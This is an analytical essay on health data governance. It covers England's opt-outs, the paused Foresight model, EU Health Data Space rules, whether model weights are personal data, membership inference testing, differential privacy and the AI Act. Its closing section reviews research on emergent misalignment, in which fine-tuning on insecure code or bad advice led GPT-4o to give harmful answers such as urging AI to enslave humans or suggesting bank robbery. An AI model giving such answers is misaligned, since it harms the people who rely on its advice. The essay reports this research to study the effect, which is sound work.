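Pooling could still make such mistakes easier to find. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the bias because they could link costs to diagnoses and laboratory results for the same patients, and European researchers will be able to request the same combination. These researchers would also need to know each patient's group, which many health records do not show, and the scores that a company's model gave those patients. The scores are not among the 17 categories of data that holders must share, though a hospital may have stored them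 in its records. Before granting a permit, an access body could reduce the need for this work by asking applicants to name their training target and say how they will compare it with patients' actual health in each group.

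## Whether a right to opt out makes the use legitimate

At English rates, opt-outs cost health datasets little, so a government can afford to offer one. It is a separate question whether offering one justifies using everybody else's records. Defenders of the default say that anyone who objects can leave, so the people who stay have accepted the use. That is true only of people who had a real choice. Ana has one if:

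- she knows that researchers use records like hers and that she can refuse;
- she understands what her refusal covers;
- she can refuse without much trouble;
- her refusal stops the use she objects to.

If a patient never hears of the opt-out, her silence doesn't show whether she agrees to the use. If she opts out and researchers use her record anyway, she may be worse off than if there were no opt-out, because she believes she is protected and will not look for another way to object.

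England has had opt-outs for a decade, and one AI project there shows how these conditions can fail.

### Foresight

Foresight is a prediction model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the coded medical histories of most people in England. It is a national successor to the model of the same name that Kraljevic and colleagues described in 2022. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the researchers used de-identified records of about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster about the project, gives a figure of 51 million patients for the training itself. Like Comet, the model predicts the next entry in a medical record and cannot hold a conversation, although NHS England compares it to ChatGPT.

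The records came from about 30 datasets, according to *CCU078*, the project's entry in a public register run by Health Data Research UK, the national institute for health data science. They covered hospital care, maternity, mental health services, dispensed medicines and deaths. They also included GP records that the health service began collecting in 2020 solely for Covid-19 planning and research.

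It therefore matters whether Foresight was a Covid project, and the register entry supports both answers. Its title refers to "patient trajectories across the COVID-19 pandemic", and its summary mentions identifying vulnerable people in future pandemics. But the stated public benefit is a single model for all diseases, which might screen patients for any illness or simulate clinical trials.

The researchers accepted the limit. Their slides, *UK AI 2025*, state that the data were available only for research related to Covid-19. Campaigners at medConfidential say that the organisers barely mentioned this at the launch in May 2025 and stressed it only after the trouble started. That is a little unfair, since Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported the limit on 8 May, weeks before GPs objected. The campaigners have a better point about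 the model itself, because the limit restricts what researchers may ask Foresight, but they had already trained it on every kind of illness in the records.

### The GPs' objection

A joint committee of the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) raised the objection. GPs are legally responsible for their patients' records, and the committee said nobody had told it that data collected for Covid research were training an AI model. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the Information Commissioner, as Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that patients must be able to trust that nobody uses their data beyond what they have permitted. NHS England had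 verbally promised to improve its processes, and the BMA wanted the promise in writing, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

NHS England agreed to the pause while its data protection officer carried out a review. It also defended the project. Only approved researchers had worked on the data, inside NHS England's secure environment, and NHS staff checked any results before they could leave. The companies that supplied the computing power could not see the data or the model. The researchers worked under an agreement with a consortium convened by the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of HDR UK, and a GP advisory group had reviewed the agreement.

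This last answer seems accurate but irrelevant. medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the regulator dated 6 July, quotes NHS England minutes showing that the GP advisory group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in December 2023. The GPs had reviewed an umbrella agreement for pandemic research, and the centre later approved Foresight under it through its own process, which included members of the public. The campaigners found no sign that either the GP group or NHS England's independent Advisory Group for Data had looked at the model.

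NHS England evidently saw a problem with this arrangement. According to the complaint, it decided in early June 2025 to suspend Foresight and end the centre's power to approve new projects. The Advisory Group for Data then examined the centre's approved projects that were waiting to start and declined to support most of them.

The regulator's conclusions are harder to establish. The BMA had complained as well, and the only account of the outcome is in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a hostile article about a different project. It says that HDR UK told the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) it had made no decisions about the data, and that the ICO accepted both this and that Foresight was a Covid project, and held NHS England responsible. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025) shows that the office withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone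 asked to see it. The investigation report does not seem to be public either, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

A year and a half after the pause, the project is still on hold. In passages medConfidential quotes from an August 2026 preprint, the researchers report that they had trained several versions of the model and tested its predictions of Covid outcomes, but had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. The campaigners conclude that the claims made at the launch had no basis. The researchers may instead have had early results that nobody outside could check. Either way, the public has no evidence of how well the model works, and according to medConfidential nobody has submitted it to the Advisory Group for approval.

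### Which refusals counted

When the health service collected the pandemic GP data used to train Foresight, it left out the records of people with a type 1 opt-out, but it did not apply the National Data Opt-Out. ZME Science reported that no opt-out covered hospital visits, vaccination records or national registries.

| Ana's opt-out | Her GP history | Her hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| None | Used | Used |
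| National Data Opt-Out | Used | Used |
| Type 1 | Left out | Used |
| Both | Left out | Used |

She had no way to keep her emergency visit out of the training data. More than three million people had a National Data Opt-Out at the time, but it did not affect whether researchers could use their records for Foresight.

There were two possible reasons for ignoring the opt-out, and they are hard to reconcile. One is the exception for controlling infectious disease. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate in the pandemic but argues that the emergency rules had wound down before Foresight began. The other is that the data identified nobody. An NHS England spokesperson quoted by DESIblitz said the training data were anonymised, so data protection law did not apply. A few weeks later, NHS England agreed to review whether the project was upholding the principles of that law.

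The claim of anonymity is doubtful. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three children. The data omit her name and the children's dates of birth but include the dates of her maternity care. About 1,600 babies are born in England on an average day. If 400 of those mothers had another child within the next 1,000 days, fewer than one of them, on average, would share any given second date. Two dates would therefore usually be enough to identify one woman, and the code that links her records could then be used to find the rest of them. Someone would have to know the dates, have access to the secure environment and break its rules, so the risk to any one woman is small, but it is still a good reason to call the data pseudonymised rather than anonymous.

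Foresight also did badly on the other conditions. Before the launch, patients could have learned of it only by searching a research register, and only more than a year after the centre approved it. The health service's explanations would also have misled them about what opting out did. NHS Kent and Medway, a regional health body, tells patients that the national opt-out stops the NHS from using or sharing their "confidential information" for research and planning. Few readers will guess that a hospital record no longer counts as confidential information in this sense once someone removes the name.

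Of the two opt-outs, only the type 1 had some effect, and it was also the more awkward to set. Patients have to ask their GP practice for it, whereas they can set the national opt-out in an app. According to medConfidential, practices with high type 1 rates seem to ask new patients about it when they register, while NHS England left the question out of its national registration process.

### What people think they have chosen

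The best recent evidence on what patients know is Understanding Patient Data's *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. Its third survey questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,279 people aged 16 and over between 14 and 18 May 2026, and 27 percent thought they had opted out. Some may have meant the type 1 opt-out. But even if nobody had both kinds, the national and type 1 rates add up to less than 9 percent, so at least two-thirds of those who thought they had opted out were wrong.

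Besides the 36 percent who did not know they could opt out, 21 percent were unsure. If these answers come from a single question, as they appear to, only 16 percent knew about the opt-out and knew they had not used it, so they are the only people who clearly decided not to opt out. The survey covers the whole United Kingdom while the national opt-out applies only to England, which makes the comparison less exact, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

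People who believe they have opted out were more confident than respondents overall that the NHS protects their data (64 percent against 52 percent) and more likely to support using patient data to develop digital tools (42 percent against 35 percent). Understanding Patient Data takes this as a sign of informed caution and a wish for control. That may be right for those who really opted out. For the majority who didn't, a likelier explanation is that they mistook some other form or setting for the opt-out.

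Support also depends on the use. Although 89 percent were comfortable with the use of their own data, 49 percent said it depended on the situation. About half supported NHS partnerships with universities, and 35 percent supported partnerships with technology companies. In the 20 British and Irish studies that Stockdale and colleagues reviewed, people worried about whether an organisation could keep the data safe and why it wanted them. A patient who trusts a university but not a software company cannot express that through the national opt-out, which is a single yes or no.

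Opt-out rules take time to explain. When NHS England held a public deliberation on data, it had to describe four kinds of opt-out: the national opt-out, the type 1 opt-out, and those for particular programmes and particular studies. The most involved participants discussed them over five workshops totalling 18 hours, whereas ordinary patients get a web page.

The tracker also asked people whether they remembered three news stories. It asked those who remembered a story whether it had made them more or less supportive of using patient data, and more or less likely "to opt out (or stay opted out)".

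| Story | Remembered it | More supportive | Not more supportive | More likely to opt out | Not more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New law for a single patient record | 40 percent | 51 percent | 17 percent | 30 percent | 37 percent |
| UK Biobank | 31 percent | 43 percent | 24 percent | 29 percent | 32 percent |
| Palantir | 33 percent | 35 percent | 33 percent | 41 percent | 29 percent |

Only the stories about Palantir seem to have pushed people towards opting out.

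### The Federated Data Platform

Palantir built the Federated Data Platform, and a campaign against the company's role grew through 2026. In July, NHS England admitted that its documents had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data on the platform (Stan, 2026, *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*). The National Data Guardian, the official adviser on patient confidentiality, had not known about this access and asked for an explanation, according to Digital Health News. In September, Nicholson (2026) reported in *Palantir's NHS platform expands into GP patient data sharing* that data from five GP surgeries were flowing into the platform.

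A third of adults remembered the stories, and 41 percent of them said they were more likely to opt out as a result, which is about one adult in seven. Stanciuc reported that opt-outs actually rose by about one person in a thousand over four months. Most people who say they are more likely to opt out evidently do nothing, or think they have already opted out.

The few people who opt out to protest against Palantir don't get what they wanted, because the health service does not apply the opt-out to the platform. It has a reasonable basis for this. If a hospital uses the platform to schedule operations, removing everyone who has opted out of research could make them lose their place in the queue. But then the opt-out is the wrong remedy, and a health service that knows people are using it for this purpose should tell them plainly that it does not cover the platform.

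### The same GP data for UK Biobank

In 2026 the government also reopened the pandemic GP collection. A new Direction, a formal instruction from the health secretary to NHS England, allows uses beyond Covid, and UK Biobank is to receive its volunteers' GP records from the collection.

Using the UK Biobank volunteers' records is much easier to defend to them than Foresight, because it rests on an opt-in. When they joined, they agreed that researchers could follow their health through their medical records. medConfidential objects that the health service collected the data under a promise of "Covid only", which ministers have now broken. The government made that promise to GPs and every patient, and the volunteers' consent cannot release it from what it told everyone else. The practical harm to people outside UK Biobank is small as long as only volunteers' records are shared, but they have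 less reason to believe the next such promise.

UK Biobank also shows how little consent can protect people once researchers have their data. Its volunteers had about as much choice as any research project offers. Yet *The European Health Data Space*, the interview study, mentions that a pseudo-scientific group with racist aims used their anonymised data. medConfidential says that copies of the data have leaked online and that Biobank's analysis platform had a function for downloading everything. With Foresight, patients had almost no choice, but nobody has reported that any data left the secure environment.

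### Taiwan's court

Taiwan's Constitutional Court has ruled directly on this question. Taiwan has a single public health insurer that covers nearly everyone, and researchers have long used its claims data. In 2012 a group of citizens asked the insurer to stop sharing their data for purposes unrelated to insurance. It refused, and the ordinary courts sided with it.

In August 2022 the Constitutional Court upheld the rule in the privacy law that lets public bodies and academic institutions use health data for research without consent, if the results do not identify anyone. But it found the safeguards inadequate because no independent authority supervised the protection of personal data, no statute clearly set out how the insurer could store the data and pass them on, and people had no right to ask the insurer to stop. The court gave the legislature three years to fill these gaps. If the legislature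 missed the deadline, people could demand that the insurer stop sharing their data even without a new law. A separate law on managing the insurance data followed.

Under the ruling, an opt-out is necessary but far from sufficient. A government that had offered one would still have lost if it lacked a clear statute or an independent supervisor.

### Article 71 and the four conditions

The main strength of the right to refuse under Article 71 of the European regulation is that it is easy to use. Ana will not have to give a reason, and every country must provide a simple way to refuse. Whether she knows about this right will depend on her government.

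*The European Health Data Space* draws on interviews with 27 experts in 23 countries, conducted between March and August 2024. Most worked for national health institutes or data agencies, and none was interviewed as an ordinary citizen. They disagreed about how prominently to publicize the right to opt out. Some wanted every citizen to get a letter. One said there is no right to opt out "if you create a little software somewhere" and never tell anyone. Another wanted the opt-out to be accessible but "not too much in your face either", and a third would prefer people "not even to think about opting out", saying that mass refusals would ruin the research.

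An opt-out justifies the use of data only if people notice it, but the people who run the system have a reason to hope they don't. In 2024, for example, news coverage of the coming European law led so many people to send objections to Findata, Finland's data permit authority, that its other work fell behind. A government could reasonably accept some delay of that kind as a result of telling people about their right to opt out.

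The effect of opting out will be difficult to understand everywhere. Ana would need to understand that her refusal doesn't affect existing permits or cover research under other national laws, and that a hospital abroad may still make its own record of her available.

A refusal has more effect under the European rule than under England's. If the researchers had trained Foresight under the European rule, Ana's refusal would have covered her hospital records as well as her GP history, even in coded form, provided that someone could match her to them and the country had not used its override. But she would have had to refuse before the project was approved. The public heard about Foresight more than a year after its approval, so a patient who opted out on reading the news would have been too late under Article 71 too. To keep her records out of one particular project, a patient would have to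 hear of it while the access body was still considering the application, and few people will follow such applications. In practice, Article 71 lets people refuse secondary use in general, before they know what it will be.

### Legitimacy without individual choice

Some people think all this asks too much of the opt-out, because a use of health data is legitimate if an elected parliament has authorised it, independent bodies supervise it and courts can stop it. Estonia's statement on the European regulation comes close to this view, since it relies on the law's other safeguards to keep the processing lawful and secure. Nobody asks each citizen before counting deaths or cancers, and few people regard those registers as illegitimate. One interviewed expert thought people are busy and want institutions to be "trustworthy enough they don't have to worry about it".

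This view is persuasive for the majority who have made no knowing choice. If only about one person in six knows of the opt-out and has not used it, the opt-out cannot justify using most people's records. That use needs another justification, and the obvious candidate is a clear law with working supervision. People also say they worry about competence and motive, which a supervisor can check and a patient usually can't.

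This argument is less persuasive about people who have refused. Once three million people have accepted a health service's invitation to opt out, a good statute does not make it acceptable to keep using their data under a definition of "confidential" that they never saw. A parliament could decide to offer no opt-out at all, as Estonia would have liked to be free to do. That would at least be honest, and on any theory it is easier to defend than offering an opt-out that does not work.

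The appeal to law and oversight does not justify Foresight, which fell short on supervision as well as on patient choice. Parliament and ministers had allowed the use of GP data for Covid, but the project's stated benefits went far beyond that. An independent group existed to examine such projects, but apparently it never saw this one.

A complaint from GPs stopped Foresight. They could insist on an answer because the law makes them responsible for their patients' records. Ali (2026), a GP trainee writing in October, warns in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* of a proposed shift in control over those records from clinicians to politicians. A minister answerable to Parliament has a better democratic claim to decide than a GP does. But in 2025 ministers were praising Foresight in its press release, and if they had also controlled the GP data, it is not clear who would have asked for the pause.

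## What data rules can control once a model is trained

The pause stopped Foresight's researchers from using the records further, but it did not undo the training they had already done. Under the European Health Data Space, data law can affect a model when the health data access body decides whether to grant a permit, when the developer asks to take the model out of the secure processing environment, and when a patient later refuses to let their data be used.

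The permit determines who may train a model and for what purpose. After that, most of the remaining control is over what can be downloaded, because Article 73 lets only non-personal data leave the environment. The company can take out the heart-attack model's weights only if they count as anonymous rather than personal data, in which case the GDPR stops applying to them.

### Whether model weights are personal data

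A file of weights holds millions or billions of numbers and no names, so a developer might assume that it is anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator had requested, rejects that assumption. Training can leave information about individuals "absorbed" in the weights, and someone may be able to get it out again. Regulators should therefore judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could:

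- extract that person's data from the weights themselves;
- obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

Some models are clearly not anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that voice. The heart-attack model instead forecasts the health of new patients, so the company would have to produce evidence that it is anonymous. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, sets out a method for doing this based on the opinion.

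Whether a trained model counts as personal data can depend on who will have it. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a regulator may ask for less testing of a model that only a company's employees can access than of one that anybody can download. But if the company's staff are likely to pass the weights to someone who could identify patients, the weights are personal data for the company too. A contract that forbids customers from trying to identify patients does not count as a legal prohibition, and can only add to technical protection.

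In July 2026 the EDPB added a more precise test in its draft guidelines on anonymisation. The test separates what a model reveals about Ana from what it reveals about people like her. It compares a model trained on all the data with one trained the same way on the same data without Ana's record. If someone can draw a conclusion about Ana from the first model but not from the second, the conclusion depends on her record, and the weights may be personal data. If both models support the same conclusion, it comes from the wider population and does not count. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), and the final text may differ.

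The harbour district model put Ana's risk of stopping metformin at 40 percent with or without her record. The model would pass this anonymity test, even though she went without a glucose sensor because of its forecast. The EDPB gives the example of a bank that learns from old loans which kinds of customers fail to repay, then marks a new applicant as a bad risk. The old data can still be anonymous. Checking for anonymity protects the people in the training data from exposure, but it isn't meant to protect anyone from a model's conclusions about their group.

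### Testing for traces of a patient

The best-studied test is membership inference, in which a tester tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Models often fit the records they were trained on a little better than similar records they weren't trained on. Suppose a tester who already has Ana's history gives the heart-attack model the first part and looks at the probability it assigns to each event that followed. If the model gives Ana's metformin prescription a probability of 20 percent, and comparison models that the tester trained without her record give it about 5 percent, her record was probably in the training data.

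How much a person's inclusion in the training data reveals depends on the dataset. Inclusion in a pool that covers a whole country reveals almost nothing. But the company trained only on people with diabetes, so someone who knew little about Ana beyond her emergency visit might learn her diagnosis by finding out that she was included. The test is less reliable, though, when the tester knows less to begin with.

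A test that finds no patients exposed by a model may be too weak to detect them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, by Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE (2026), gives the example of a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If a developer runs it on 1,000 training records, it should flag about one by chance even if the model exposes nobody. If it flags three, the developer cannot tell whether two patients are exposed, because chance alone would produce three or more flags about 8 percent of the time. The test can therefore miss several exposed people in every thousand, a level the paper calls the test's detection limit.

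Testing more records lowers that limit as a percentage but not as a number of people. With a million training records, chance would produce about 1,000 flags, give or take about 30. Forty exposed patients could easily go unnoticed among them, yet the EDPB's standard applies to every individual.

An attacker would also be unable to tell the forty real flags from the thousand false ones. The EDPB gives the example of someone who correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell which of the inferred salaries is correct. It concludes that this does not identify anyone. A better test could remove this protection.

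Brännvall and colleagues want developers to validate these tests on cases where the answer is known, as laboratories do. A developer can plant invented records in a training set and see how many the test finds. They also recommend reporting results for the most exposed patients, because an average hides these results. These patients are often outliers, such as people with very rare diseases, and may be the ones fuller data is supposed to help.

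The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports that models trained on more data are less vulnerable to privacy attacks, but that removing the risk this way would take impractically large datasets. The centre recommends privacy-enhancing technology instead.

### Limiting any one patient's influence

The standard technology of this kind is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result. In its simplest form, training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

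P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S),

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less difference Ana's record can make. Developers usually achieve this by capping how far any one patient can move the weights at each training step and then adding random noise.

If an attacker starts out thinking Ana is equally likely to be in the data or not, ε limits how sure the attacker can become, whatever else he knows and whatever method he uses.

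| ε | Largest factor by which Ana's record can change a probability | Most certain the attacker can become that she was included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52 percent |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73 percent |
| 3 | 20 | 95 percent |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97 percent |

Differential privacy gives strong protection when its privacy parameter, epsilon, is 0.1. At 8, the guarantee alone rules out very little, although real attacks may be far less successful than it allows. For large models, strict limits often make predictions too imprecise, so developers choose looser ones and add tests. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which epsilon values are small enough.

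A differential privacy guarantee also depends on whether it covers a single record or all of a patient's data. If a developer applies it to each hospital visit and a patient has had five, the limit for all of that patient's data is five times ε. The noise probably reduces accuracy most for small groups, because the model has few patients to learn their patterns from and the cap restricts how much each one can contribute. An access body that insisted on a strict limit could therefore make a model safer to release but less accurate for minorities in the data.

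### How authorities check models now

Finland already has to decide whether models may leave its secure environment. Its data permit authority, Findata, first asks applicants to complete a questionnaire on how they built the model and how people will use it. Attack testing is one question among many, according to Brännvall and colleagues. They call most evidence of this kind indirect, because it supports a judgement about the risk without measuring it.

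For a simple model, a questionnaire may be enough evidence that the model has not retained individual patients' records. Brännvall and colleagues describe a hospital that fits a formula with a handful of coefficients to data from several thousand patients and finds that it works about equally well on patients it was not fitted to. A few coefficients have little room to store anyone's history. A model with billions of weights can retain details of individual records, and a questionnaire is weak evidence that it has not.

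Some British organisations prefer to keep models inside the secure environments where they were trained. HIC Services, which runs such an environment for research data, reviews trained models and reserves the right not to release them. Dementias Platform UK's *AI Risk Report* recommends releasing as few models as possible without hindering research. Researchers may want to export a model to publish it, train it further on other data or use it in clinics, but the report argues that none of these strictly requires the model to leave.

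The heart-attack company could likewise leave its weights inside the secure environment and let hospitals send queries. An operator can restrict who sends queries and shut the service down, whereas nobody can recall weights once they have been copied. But customers can still keep the answers, spread their questions over many accounts, and sometimes learn who was in the data even when the service returns only a label such as "high risk". European secure environments are also designed for time-limited projects, so a company might struggle to run a commercial product from one for years.

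### When a patient refuses after training

If the access body releases the weights and Ana opts out a year later, her refusal comes too late under Article 71. Even a rule that deleted her record immediately would not change the weights. Training on each patient's record adjusts many of the same weights, so nobody can isolate Ana's contribution and remove it.

Developers and regulators could mean several things by erasure.

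| Step | Effect | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete Ana's record from the training data | The next version will not learn from it | The present model does not change |
| Train again from the start without her | Removes her influence completely | Expensive, and needs the original data |
| Split patients among, say, 20 smaller models at the outset and retrain only hers | Removes her influence at about a twentieth of the cost | Each smaller model learns from fewer patients |
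| Adjust the finished weights to cancel her influence | Cheaper than retraining | Hard to verify, and may leave other patients more exposed |
| Filter what the model gives out | Keeps some information from users | The weights do not change |
| Delete the model | Removes everything | Everyone who uses the model loses it |

Retraining is harder still for a model trained under the European Health Data Space, because the company loses access to the records when its permit ends. Once the working copy is gone, nobody can easily retrain the model without Ana or repeat the comparison between D and D′. Brännvall and colleagues point out that an archived test report lets someone review the original assessment but not run it again. They also doubt that a test on thousands of records can show that any particular patient is safe.

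The EDPB's draft guidelines do not cover the duty to erase. The download rule suggests that the duty will seldom apply to released weights. If the weights are anonymous, Ana has nothing to erase under the GDPR. If they are personal data, the access body should not have released them. The difficult case is when the access body makes a mistake, or when a new kind of attack later overturns a finding of anonymity. The EDPB says that the data should then count as personal again, and that whoever processes them becomes accountable. The company could withdraw its own copy but not the copies it had sold.

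Regulators have stronger powers if the training was unlawful. The EDPB says they may order a developer to erase part of the dataset, all of it, or the model itself, if that is proportionate, and may consider whether retraining would be enough. A hospital that buys a model containing personal data should check that the developer obtained the data lawfully. But if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the EDPB thinks the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of using it. A regulator could still punish the breach, but the developer would have a strong incentive to make the model anonymous before anyone complained.

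The better remedies come before training. The EDPB suggests that companies relying on a legitimate interest could wait a reasonable period between collecting data and using them, so that people can object, and could offer an unconditional opt-out. The European regulation includes the unconditional opt-out but not the waiting period.

A model is safe to release when it would be nearly the same without any one person's data, so one person's refusal has almost no effect on which patients it ranks first or whose illness it misses. Refusals can change a model's values only when many similar people refuse, and then the change may well be for the worse, because the model learns less about them.

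### The AI Act's rule on representative data

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products, so it can apply to a model even after its data have become anonymous. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must suit the people on whom the system will be used, and the developer must look for, and try to correct, biases that could harm them.

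*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) explains that high-risk systems in healthcare include emergency triage and medical devices that an outside body must assess. Those devices include tools for diagnosis, screening and prediction, so the heart-attack model would probably qualify. The clinic's list of patients to telephone is harder to classify. A model that predicts costs may not be a medical device, and Article 10 might not apply to it unless a public authority used it to decide who was eligible for care.

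According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed companies' duties for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act.

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already under safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

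Both new dates fall before March 2029, when developers can first apply for data through the European Health Data Space, so high-risk models trained on that data will have to comply from the start. Brodersen and colleagues write that, under the Act's original terms, models already on sale could stay in use without complying unless their makers substantially modified them, although those used by public administrations had to comply by 2030. A hospital could therefore be using an older model, trained on narrower data, alongside a new one that had to meet Article 10.

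The Omnibus also widens the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a developer who wants to compare error rates between ethnic groups but worries about processing such sensitive information, though only if the hospital recorded ethnicity.

Of the rules on data, Article 10 probably comes closest to affecting a model's values in the second sense, meaning whose errors the model tolerates. A developer who must look for bias is more likely to notice that a model misses more patients in one group than in another. But the article is mainly about the data, and the experiments with hospital records showed that better representation does not reliably equalise errors. The Act's separate duties on accuracy, risk management and human oversight deal more directly with how a system performs.

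### What a permit leaves to the developer

An access body checks a project's purpose, its need for the data and its safeguards, but does not run the finished model to see which patients it ranks first. The body would have had little reason to treat Obermeyer and colleagues' cost and illness models differently, although the illness model flagged nearly twice as many Black patients as the cost model. Both could meet the permit's conditions with the same records, and reviewers checking the weights would look only for traces of individual patients.

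Developers can also avoid the European permit system. They can train on Cosmos if they have access to it, on volunteers' data from UK Biobank, or on records bought from hospitals elsewhere. No health data access body then sees the model's weights. The AI Act still applies if the model enters the European market. If the model is high-risk, its maker would have to show that American or British records represent the European patients on whom doctors will use it.

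The permit system has the least control over language models, because most of their training happens before any patient records are involved. A company that wanted to fine-tune a model to write discharge letters would bring it into the secure environment and train it further on hospital notes. The access body could refuse to provide the notes or to release the fine-tuned weights. It could not control what the model had already learned, and the company could fine-tune the same model on notes from a hospital outside Europe without applying for a permit.

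## Whether changing the training data changes a model's values

A health data access body controls which records a developer may use, but not the training target or the finished model. How much it can influence a model's values therefore depends on where those values come from.

### Two views of data as a lever

On one view, a model's values come from its training data. Its weights start out as random numbers, which favour no patient over another, and training changes them only in response to examples. Developers cannot write into the weights that a woman's chest pain deserves as much attention as a man's, only supply records in which doctors did or did not give it that attention. What a model learns early also tends to last. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models drift back under further training to tendencies from pretraining, the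 first and longest stage, in which they learn to predict text. If this view is right, whoever governs the data also determines the values of every model trained on it. A public body that controls a country's health records could then influence those values before any company has weights to copy or sell.

The opposing view is that the developer's choices determine a model's values. Obermeyer and colleagues got very different lists of patients from the same records by changing the training target from cost to illness. A language model is first trained to predict the next word of a web page, which has little to do with how to treat a worried patient. *Desired behaviors*, an article on how machine learning took up ethics, traces alignment problems to the gap between that target and what developers want, which is a model that follows instructions helpfully and safely. Developers close the gap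 later by fine-tuning the model on conversations they have chosen and by giving it standing instructions when they release it. A hospital then decides how to use the output, such as how high a risk score must be before a nurse phones. On this view, a government that wants fair triage should write rules for triage rather than rules about who may use records.

Researchers disagree about what happens when developers change only a model's training data and keep the target and the later training the same. Since 2025, they have run many experiments of this kind on language models. Most of these experiments measure how a model behaves in conversation.

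### Bad advice and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with replies that contained security flaws without warning of them. Then they asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to score the harm in each answer. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50 percent. The team calls this emergent misalignment because researchers use "emergent" for unexpected behaviours that appear only in sufficiently large or capable models.

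Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code also did not have it when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. The effect therefore seems to depend on both what the examples contain and what they imply about the assistant's intentions.

Turner and colleagues got a similar result in 2025 with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report a misalignment rate of up to 40 percent in that work.

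In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effects of fine-tuning GPT-4o on advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each field and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each set and tested it on 44 prompts. Wrong answers made the model misaligned in every field, and correct answers did not. For example, when a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

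The team also found that one internal feature became more active after the bad fine-tuning. In ordinary text, this feature responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. The researchers suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character likely to give it, which makes other bad answers more likely too.

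In the same work, the researchers mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers in a set of 6,000, and mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the answers were wrong. For insecure code it took 75 percent. This suggests that developers who train on poor medical text should worry. But the misalignment was easy to undo. After the team further trained a copy of GPT-4o, already fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. A similar number of correct health answers brought the rate down to 0.5 percent.

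This is some of the best evidence for the second view, since a little later training outweighed a lot of earlier training. But on a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour had not quite returned to their original level. The copy repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

### How well the effect holds up

Several teams have since tried to reproduce these results, and the size of the effect varies widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and gave them 240 unfinished sentences to complete. They counted a model as misaligned only if it did worse than a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models showed it in each of two training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion weights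 each. They also note that the original researchers had selected their eight questions for interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate of misaligned answers was 6 percent, compared with 20 percent on the selected questions.

When training on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein could usually prevent misbehavior outside the coding task by stopping early. In five of the seven affected runs, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the task before it began to misbehave elsewhere. Betley and colleagues had doubted that stopping early would work.

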